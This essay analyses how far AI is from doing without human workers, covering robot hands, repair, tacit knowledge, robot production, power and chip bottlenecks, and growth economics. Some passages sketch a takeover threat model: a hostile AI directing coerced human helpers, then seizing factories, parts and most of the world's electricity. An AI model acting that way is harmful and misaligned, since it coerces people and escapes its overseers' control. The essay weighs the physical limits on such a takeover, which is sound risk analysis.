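The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made the best-known case that humanoid robots will remain clumsy. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, starts with the history of robot hands. Engineers developed grippers with two parallel fingers in the 1960s, and these are still the most common kind. He wrote that nobody had built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

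Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to solve the problem by training robots on videos of people using their hands. Learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which is an encouraging precedent. Brooks replies that those successes depended on choosing the right data and preparing it well. Speech systems, for example, process sound with methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs to hear. A video of someone picking up an egg shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and robots have nothing comparable for collecting the missing data.

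Brooks also cites a colleague, Benjie Holson, who estimates that robots trained by demonstration work to a precision of one to three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels but may not be enough for other tasks on Holson's list of things an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's hand. Brooks concludes that it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human workers within decades. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.

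Robots might not need human-like touch. Collier mentions the argument that robot hands could combine pressure sensors with infrared, much as self-driving cars use radar and laser sensors to make up for the limits of their cameras. Lee adds that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

By late 2026, the best robot hands had improved enough to weaken part of Brooks's case. Hindustan Times reports that they now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, but dexterity doesn't mean they can survive years of factory work. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) found in October that competition among Chinese suppliers was driving prices down, but developers had yet to prove that hands with several fingers could do industrial tasks reliably and at a competitive cost.

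### Batteries, wear and repair

A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. A failed elbow motor is a minor problem if a technician can replace it. Without people, another robot would have to replace it with a motor that robots had made.

If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making the spare parts, then a fifth of all robot labour goes into keeping robots working. If each repair takes more than 100 hours, the robots can't keep up and their numbers fall, no matter how intelligent the AI directing them is. People now make most of the parts and do most of the repairs, so nobody knows how much robot labour repairs would take.

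In one of the best-documented factory trials, a humanoid robot made by Figure spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, ending in November 2025. It moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). The figures come from the robot's manufacturer, though BMW hasn't disputed them. With ten-hour shifts, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or roughly half the working days in eleven months. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* adds that the robot did only one task, in an area prepared for it, while people nearby switched between jobs and dealt with exceptions.

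The Chinese bearing workshop reports that its robots handled more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, with a success rate above 98 percent. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The reported total works out to about one part a minute, which a single robot could roughly manage, so the 1,000 hours are probably the combined total for all 15 robots. If so, each ran for less than 100 hours in a year. At a 98 percent success rate, a robot working continuously would fail about once every half-hour.

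Falling prices might make up for some of this fragility, since an AI could tolerate frequent breakdowns if replacements were cheap. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that machines that move real loads might become about four times cheaper, with nothing like the exponential gains of computer chips. Yet the average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025. A shift to smaller models may explain part of that fall, but Brooks's limit now looks too low for humanoids in general.

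Many of the jobs that keep AI running are also done in places that are hard on machines. Hindustan Times describes dusty factories, greasy kitchens and the outdoors as the most difficult settings for a robot that must repeat a task for years. Mines and power lines are among the worst of these, and results from a tidy car plant are weak evidence of how robots would perform there.

### The last 1 per cent of each job

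Lee expects most automation to come from specialised machines. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid and may do 90 per cent of a task if someone puts the box of parts beside it. Companies would then automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, keep a person for the rest and expand production. The rest can take a long time to automate. Lee says Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of cases correctly about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

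Small error rates add up over a long job. Fakti.bg's *How Google’s Humanoid Robots Started Working at the Mercedes Factory* reports, without naming a source, that Apollo 2 humanoids running Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96 per cent of the time at assembling and packing components in tests at Mercedes. If a repair took 20 steps and a robot had a 96 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would complete the repair without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance per step, that would rise to 98 per cent. A robot that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do better, unless the mistake had broken something.

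Geography makes the remaining jobs harder to eliminate. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one hour a day, someone has to be there. Many such jobs are scattered around the world, so a small group of people living in one place couldn't do them all.

Lee therefore treats humanoids as the main sign to watch. If specialised robots multiplied but humanoids did not, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any automation of the chain as progress, although she accepts that the last jobs might require humanoids or something stranger. Car makers want humanoids because many of their plants were built for human bodies and are expensive to convert. Renault runs 11,000 conventional robots and plans to have 350 humanoids at work by the end of 2027, yet it calls human dexterity and quick decisions irreplaceable, according to Centrum.cz. City News Service reports that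 humanoids are unlikely to take over skilled work in car making, such as wiring and welding, for at least eight years. Fixed robots already weld in many factories, but a self-sufficient AI would also need machines that could do such work wherever something needed repair.

Commercial incentives may not be enough to make AI self-sufficient. A company saves money by replacing 99 workers out of 100, but it has no reason to replace the last one if a person costs less than the machine. Self-sufficient AI would have to replace that worker too. Cotra again points to general-purpose robots, which could take over the remaining jobs without a separate business case for each.

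### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, which they use but haven't written down, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. An AI trained on every textbook would lack this knowledge too.

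Cotra gives two replies. Companies could train AI on the job, because AI that did a technician's work would be profitable, and the AI would learn the tacit knowledge before the technician disappeared. Or AI might become so good at learning that it could read the manuals, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

They disagree about how profitable this training would be. Lee questions whether chip plants would run much faster without people, since he expects machines already do most of the routine work. Without a large speedup, the owner would save only some wages. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more plants, because demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, is adding capacity. Collier points out that American efforts to make more chips at home have run short of trained workers. Lee agrees that more plants would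 be profitable, but he suspects the main obstacle is passing on knowledge that Taiwanese experts find hard to put into words. That would make automating this knowledge both more valuable and more difficult.

The reply about training on the job is convincing over ten years but much less so over a few months. To learn what technicians know, AI has to work alongside them in plants whose owners have installed the sensors and robots it needs. A superintelligence that emerged suddenly would have had little time for this, so it would have to learn by trial and error on the same power stations and chip plants it needed to keep running. Even Cotra's forecast therefore assumes years of preparation before AI could do without people.

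### What accelerationists offer

Robot makers make the most specific optimistic predictions. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind in less than two years. Musk promises that humanoids will bring an age of "amazing abundance". Figure's chief executive wants one humanoid design to serve millions of tasks. If Gajewski is right, he will have automated an important step, but assembling a robot from finished motors and chips is much easier than making those parts. The abundance Musk promises would benefit human customers, and it doesn't require machines that could survive without them.

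The philosophical arguments for replacement contain less detail on how machines would survive. Richard Sutton's four steps to succession concern knowledge and power, not who would maintain the machines. Faggella's test for a worthy successor doesn't cover whether it can repair its own power supply. Ginevra Davis argues that silicon needed a carbon-based species to turn it into computers, but leaves open when that need would end. Hans Moravec did expect machines to take over their own construction. In 1989 he gave humanity a century, and Lee's median date, around 2076, falls within it. Someone who welcomes succession could accept Lee's forecast and give up only the belief that succession will come soon.

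### How many people AI still needs

Self-sufficiency is a late milestone. Cotra thinks policymakers may find a weaker one more useful, based on how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs. She guesses the number is now in the tens of millions, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted.

The fewer people a hostile AI needed, the more it could do. An AI that depends on tens of millions of people needs something like a functioning society, but one that depends on a few thousand might manage with a small group of willing or coerced helpers. They might not need special training, since an AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people tolerated it. But he believes it would take tens of millions of workers, whereas Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do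 nearly all the work and leave only thousands of jobs for humans.

If AI needs 30 million people today, that number has to halve about 15 times to reach 1,000, or once every eight months to get there in ten years. In Lee's version of progress, machines do 99 per cent of each job, so AI would still need 300,000 people. If the AI population then grew a hundredfold without further automation, it would need 30 million people again.

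## How fast factories, chips and power could grow

Before AI could do without people, someone would have to build the robots to replace them, along with the factories, chips and power stations those robots need. Optimists expect AI and robots to take over this work. The accelerating physical growth that would result is called an industrial explosion.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages and expects it to start later than the intelligence explosion and run more slowly. It would start later because physical work is harder to automate. Physical jobs are more varied than AI research, and recording how people do them is expensive, whereas office work already produces documents. It would run more slowly because robot technology improves less quickly and robots take longer to copy. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency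 every year or less, AI chips every two years, and robots every one to four years. A developer who has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, while a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them.

Self-reinforcing growth would be slower in physical industry than in software, but it may be more dependable. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for it stronger in physical industry. One reason to agree is that factories already make nearly everything that factories contain, while nobody knows how long researchers can keep finding better algorithms.

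### People working under AI direction

In the first stage, AI plans the physical work that people do. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they worked. It could also redesign whole production lines and coordinate thousands of people on one project.

Forethought thinks this could raise physical output about tenfold. This is a one-off gain, so it has no doubling time. The figure comes from multiplying three rough estimates: the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and office workers displaced by AI could double the manual workforce. The product is 9 to 12. *The industrial explosion*, a summary of the same work, estimates that the increase would take a few years.

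The multiplication only works if other inputs increase too. A bricklayer who works ten times as fast needs ten times as many bricks. Forethought also acknowledges that good equipment explains part of the best firms' lead, and advice through an earpiece doesn't supply equipment. Still, this stage requires no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI became good enough at planning.

### Robots that build robots

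In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more of themselves. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would reproduce itself by making the parts for the machines that make the parts. Forethought estimates that this network could double in about a year with today's physical technology if AI did all the thinking. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

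One way to make the estimate is to compare factories' yearly output with the value of their capital. In 2022 American manufacturers used physical capital worth about 2.1 times the value they added that year. If all of that added value had been new factories and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Forethought then assumes that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, and that running them day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour, which the calculation leaves out. These assumptions cut the doubling time to a year or less.

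Another way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, at twice the average worker's pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories. Building new ones quickly costs far more, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the wages of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year. Forethought gives this method less weight, and its overall conclusion is less precise than the headline, putting initial doubling times "on the order of a few years".

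Both methods treat every dollar of output as interchangeable, but a biscuit factory can't make turbines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, addresses this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the 2017 American tables, which cover 402 industries, to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if robots replaced all its workers. He again found that it could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

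A simplified example shows why an economy that didn't need human workers could grow much faster. Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital and could make 70 units of new capital a year, after replacing what wears out. If it put all 70 into expansion, and the new capital went to work immediately, the economy would double in about a year. If it put in only 3.5, doubling would take 20 years, roughly the pace of the world economy today. Today, building more factories makes little sense without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its own workers would have much more reason to reinvest. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

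Binder assumes no new inventions, and he thinks better methods would make growth even faster. He thinks raw materials wouldn't stop growth, because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even much higher mineral prices would make little difference. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown several times over. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years at today's costs.

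These rates apply once the economy is already automated. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. His forecast therefore has much slower growth at the beginning than its headline suggests, and a takeover within months would depend on that early growth.

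### Doubling in days

Forethought's third stage depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, so machines might shrink until they assembled materials atom by atom. Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast such machines could multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Bacteria may be too simple to build an industrial economy, so Forethought takes a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine faster growth, from something like an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

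Ordinary robots could also multiply faster as they became cheaper to make. Forethought expects their number to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and each of the first three lasts a year, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take six years.

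The supply of energy would eventually stop this growth. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoids as efficient as human bodies, or about 12,500 for each person alive. Its middle estimate of the doubling time by then is a few hours, but its most aggressive estimate is less than a second, which is a good reason to distrust all such extrapolations. The comparison with biology is also weak because, as Forethought says, nobody can program a fruit fly, and the tiny machines would have to follow complicated instructions as well as reproduce.

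### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

Production of 10,000 humanoid robots a year would have to double about 13.3 times to reach 100 million a year. That would take about 13 years if production doubles every year, or 3.3 years if it doubles every quarter. Current production is already well above 10,000 a year, though estimates differ on how far above.

The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), and Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Chinese industry groups claim much more. One reported over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and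 the head of another put China's total above 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

Doubling the half-year counts gives a rough annual rate, and so a range of starting points:

| Starting output per year | Doublings to reach 100 million | One doubling a year | One every six months | One a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
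| 38,000 (Smart Analytics Global) | 11.4 | 11.4 years | 5.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 50,000 (IDC) | 11.0 | 11 years | 5.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 80,000 (highest Chinese claim) | 10.3 | 10.3 years | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |

The dispute over the count matters much less than the pace of growth, because a starting figure twice as large saves only one doubling. IDC's figure was 5.3 times the count for the same period in 2025, which means it doubled every five months. The other two research firms' figures imply a doubling about every six months.

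Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, also found a six-month doubling time but advise against projecting it forward. They estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and the consultancy Omdia counted 13,000, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). It is easy to grow quickly from such a small base. Most buyers also wanted the robots for research or marketing, so sales are weak evidence of demand for robots that do practical work. Smart Analytics Global classes over 70 per cent of shipments as industrial or commercial, which suggests stronger demand, but it predicts only half a million a year by 2030. That would be a doubling every 16 months, and at that pace production would reach 100 million a year in about 2040.

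Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years from a capable prototype to 100 million or a billion robots looks less pessimistic beside these numbers, because it is roughly what yearly doubling would give. If production doubled yearly from 50,000 and no robots wore out, the total would pass 100 million in about ten years and a billion in a little over 13. In the debate with Lee, Cotra asked whether such a trend would be worth extrapolating once everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth would then be fairly predictable, but he doubts that today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

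### What would limit robot factories

Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Money would no longer be scarce, but manufacturers would still need factories and parts. In China, a robot factory might take six to nine months to build if cost were no object. Tesla's Shanghai plant is a useful comparison because assembling a car resembles assembling a humanoid, and it went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, construction takes two years or more. Making ten million humanoids a year would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers, a small workforce by car industry standards.

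Parts are a tighter limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but humanoids also need precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical design uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if every one were used for that purpose. At the current pace of growth, humanoid production would reach that limit in less than two years. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would lower the limit further.

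Reducer makers can expand much more easily than chip makers because they don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible, and say that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. They leave out superintelligent managers and robots that help build other robots, both of which would speed up production. Their figures are therefore a guide to the first few years and may be too low for later ones.

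*AI 2027* includes both of those things. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the United States and China then set up special economic zones where AI plans everything and officials waive most regulations. AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a fully autonomous version of this economy would double in about a year, and that trade with the ordinary economy would speed up the doubling at first. They point out that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tonnes itself. That comparison covers only final assembly and leaves out the suppliers of the cars' steel, batteries and chips, so it doesn't show how fast a whole industry could reproduce itself.

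A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière's trend would give about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, so output would have to rise sixtyfold in 12 months, doubling every two months. With present designs, that many robots would also need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times what the world makes now. Kokotajlo and Lifland would answer that a superintelligence could design a robot without these reducers. It might, but someone would then have to build factories to make the replacement. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the pace as a guess, and they expected AI to arrive somewhat later than it does in the story.

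### Chips, memory and electricity

Robots and data centres depend on chips, and chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. It buys the machines that print the finest circuits from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-speed memory used with AI chips. By the start of 2026, demand from AI had made memory scarce for other buyers too.

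Slow growth in chip production might also hold back AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes sceptics who expect a cycle lasting decades, in which AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to get a little smarter again. *AI 2027* assumes faster progress is possible because better researchers get more out of the chips they have.

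Electricity has its own queue. In March 2026, Saville (2026), in *The Physical Cliff*, collected waiting times for the equipment that connects a data centre to its power supply. He runs a company that sells AI to machine shops, so he has an interest in showing that manufacturing capacity is scarce, but some of his numbers come from market researchers and the manufacturers' own order books. His figures are set beside those for robot factories here:

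| What someone has to build or deliver | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factory in China | 6–9 months at best, usually 10–12 | Denain and Rivière |
| American car plant converted to a new product | 6–10 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Switchgear, which controls and protects circuits | More than 10 months | Saville |
| Data-centre building | 12–18 months | Saville |
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years | Saville |
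| New production line for transformer steel | 3–5 years | Saville |
| Connection to the American grid | More than 5 years | Saville |
| New copper mine | More than 10 years | Saville |

A data-centre campus that draws 100 megawatts needs two to four large transformers and dozens of smaller ones. American transformer supply falls about 30 per cent short of demand. Workers wind the copper by hand, and the cores require a special steel that only one company makes in the United States. Some developers avoid the grid by building their own gas power stations, but only three companies make the largest turbines, and they have orders to fill until 2029. Stargate, the data-centre project led by OpenAI, is buying turbines for 4.5 gigawatts, enough for 45 such campuses.

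These waiting times overstate how long it takes to make a transformer. Winding a large one takes weeks and testing it takes two to four more, so buyers presumably spend most of the two and a half years in a queue. A rich or powerful enough buyer could go to the front. That would help one AI company, but it wouldn't increase the total number of transformers produced.

### Whether the slowest parts can go faster

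Optimists often cite the Second World War, when car makers switched to building tanks and aircraft. Denain and Rivière found that American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the wartime surge and 2.8 a year during it. For tanks, the annual growth factor rose from 2.6 to 4.5. More recently, Ukraine's drone makers grew from small workshops into an industry producing over two million drones a year. Production of humanoid robots is already growing as fast as wartime tank production did, so the wartime precedent mainly shows that such growth can continue at a much larger scale.

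Conversion works best when the old factory resembles the new one. A car plant has the space, the power supply and many of the machines that a robot plant needs, but it can't make transformer steel or advanced chips. The United States took four years to create a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superintelligent managers would convert factories about five times as fast as wartime planners did. If the same speedup applied to a transformer steel line, it would still take seven to 12 months to supply steel that a transformer could use.

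Very high profits could also speed up growth. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot able to replace a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, and he expects heavy investment to follow. Rodney Brooks doubts that adoption would be so quick, since even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, and businesses don't reorganise just because an interesting technology exists. Binder replies that AI workers would fit in more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of machine. He may be right about adoption, but money doesn't remove the delay in supply. Transformer prices have risen 77 per cent since 2019, and manufacturers have responded with about $1.8 billion of new North American plants, most of which open in 2027 or 2028. Binder himself expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors compete for machinery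 and builders.

AI-directed labour might increase the production of electrical transformers more than money has, because part of the shortage comes from a lack of skilled workers. The typical American transformer winder is in their mid-fifties, and few younger workers are learning the trade. An AI that watched through a headset could guide a beginner through each step. Saville thinks manual skills can't be rushed, and says welders need four years to reach aerospace standards. Close supervision might shorten that a good deal, though nobody has shown by how much. AI guidance would raise output at existing plants within months, though the supply of steel would limit the increase.

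Accelerationists can still reply that AI wouldn't have to wait for new capacity, because it could take over what already exists. Forethought expects the first robots to come from factories, machines and materials diverted from other uses. This could be very fast, but each resource can be diverted only once. Sending every planetary reducer to humanoid makers would let production grow tenfold from 50,000 a year, which is 3.3 of the 11 doublings needed to reach 100 million. Electricity has the same limit. If AI and its factories used 5 per cent of the world's power, seizing the rest would allow a little over four doublings. After that, they could grow only as fast as new power stations were built, and in Binder's model the first doubling takes four years.

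## Why one slow step can hold back the whole economy

A data centre may wait two and a half years for a transformer, however quickly AI designed the building. Computer engineers have a formula for how much such a delay matters, known as Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument behind it in 1967. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster while the rest keeps its old pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

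1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The bottom of the fraction is the job's new duration as a share of the old one. If a job takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster, that part shrinks to 0.9 days, but the other ten days remain. The whole job then takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. If AI can do 99 days' worth at that pace, the job takes just under two days, which is about 50 times faster.

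| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Sceptics and optimists can both use these numbers. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, speeding up that part beyond 100 times its original speed adds little to the overall speed. But each time the share that AI can't do shrinks by a factor of ten, the maximum overall speedup rises by a factor of ten, so automating the last few per cent raises that maximum more than all the earlier automation did.

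The formula assumes a fixed list of steps done one after another. Real organisations can overlap steps, drop some, or move people from fast steps to slow ones. An economy does this all the time, so economists use a more flexible version of the formula.

### When one input is scarce

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, which means that one task is a poor substitute for another, just as sceptics think thought is a poor substitute for chips in AI research. Output is then limited by the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

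Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. Suppose people spend half their income on each, and the elasticity is 0.5. Let *A* be the supply of writing and *B* the supply of buildings, both equal to 1 at the start. Output is

1 / (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*B*)

which also starts at 1. If AI makes writing 100 times more plentiful, output rises to 1.98. If writing becomes unlimited, 0.5/*A* falls to zero and output is exactly 2. Unlimited AI has doubled the economy and can do nothing more for it until someone finds a faster way to build. This is Amdahl's formula again, with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

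Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the general rule. If AI supplies without limit everything that now accounts for a share *p* of spending, and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *p*)) to the power σ/(1 − σ). The results depend heavily on σ, which they set at 0.3:

| What AI supplies without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
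| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (about a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of GDP | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At their preferred value, infinitely productive AI in every desk job would expand the economy by less than a fifth. Growth would then return to its old rate unless AI took on more tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that even this increase would probably take a few decades.

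The case for a low elasticity is partly historical. Aghion and colleagues point out that if it were above one, an economy could grow explosively just by adding machines, without further automation. That has not happened. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

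But all this evidence comes from machines, such as combine harvesters, that each did a few kinds of work. If AI could move between jobs as people do, the elasticity that economists measured in the past might be a poor guide. The table shows how much would change if the elasticity were 0.75 instead of 0.3.

### Why slow sectors grow

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that when productivity rises quickly in one part of an economy, the slower parts come to make up more of it. Suppose 100 workers produce software and care for the elderly, and people want equal amounts of both. At first, 50 workers do each job. Then AI makes software workers ten times as productive. Producing equal amounts now takes nine workers in software and 91 in care, and total output rises by 82 per cent. If AI makes software workers ten times as productive again, 99 of the 100 workers end up in care and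 output rises by only 9 per cent. The second gain is smaller because few workers were still in software and could be moved to care.

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, argues that slow sectors already hold back the American economy. Much of GDP comes from government or from sectors that government subsidises, and he doesn't expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well. He offers university faculty senate meetings as evidence. He expects these sectors to matter more as AI improves.

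Cowen also thinks that people will be the weak point wherever they work alongside AI. In basketball, opponents can keep attacking the worst defender, so that player may matter more than the stars. Similarly, a team of brilliant AIs and one ordinary manager may perform at about the manager's level, in which case a better model would not improve its performance. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, which after 30 years would leave people about 16 per cent richer than they would otherwise have been. He holds these views even though he describes himself as optimistic about the technology.

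His argument is good evidence against a sudden jump in GDP, but a takeover might not need one. Schools, hospitals and universities are large because people want what they provide. An AI that was expanding its own stock of robots and power stations wouldn't need them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts that some jobs, such as caring for patients with dementia, may resist automation, but argues that they aren't needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire". Machines depend on far fewer things, such as electricity and spare parts, and only those could slow a machine economy.

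Bottlenecks limit harm less than they limit growth, because making a product requires every step to work, while breaking one step can be enough to cause a disaster. Jones warns that AI could therefore bring large risks before it brings large benefits, for example if someone used it to hack the financial system.

### From invention to everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for slow change. They call AI a "normal technology", by which they mean that it may matter as much as electricity but will transform society over decades. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages with software:

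| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Some people start using the products | Individuals making simple apps |
| Adaptation | Habits, organisations and laws change to suit them | Extreme personalisation |

The stages move at different speeds, and progress in the early ones depends on information from the later ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains this with two systems that improved through feedback. AlphaZero became the best chess player in history after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have to practise on real roads, and their development has taken more than two decades. Whether a diagnostic tool works in a hospital is also harder to establish than the result of a chess game,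 which is known immediately. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

Counting users can also exaggerate how far a technology has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

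Figures from 2026 show AI adoption rising steadily. "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future", from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of American companies using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, half of American companies would use AI by early 2031, though new technologies usually spread faster midway through their adoption than at the start. Big companies are further along. McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

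Even in programming, where AI should meet the fewest obstacles, most of the gain is lost before it reaches the customer. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?". Amdahl's formula roughly explains why. If programmers produce code 2.8 times as fast and releases come out 1.3 times as fast, it is as if coding were about 36 per cent of the work of releasing software. Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent, unless AI also took over testing, design and the decision about what to build.

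National statistics show little effect from AI so far. The economist Syverson (2026) notes that a rise in American productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent a year would be substantial but would leave growth below the nearly 3 per cent of 1995–2004. He is unsure how much of any acceleration comes from AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast was annual GDP growth of 2.5 per cent in all five groups surveyed, which included economists and AI company employees. These figures can't rule out a later surge, because lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the data, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out.

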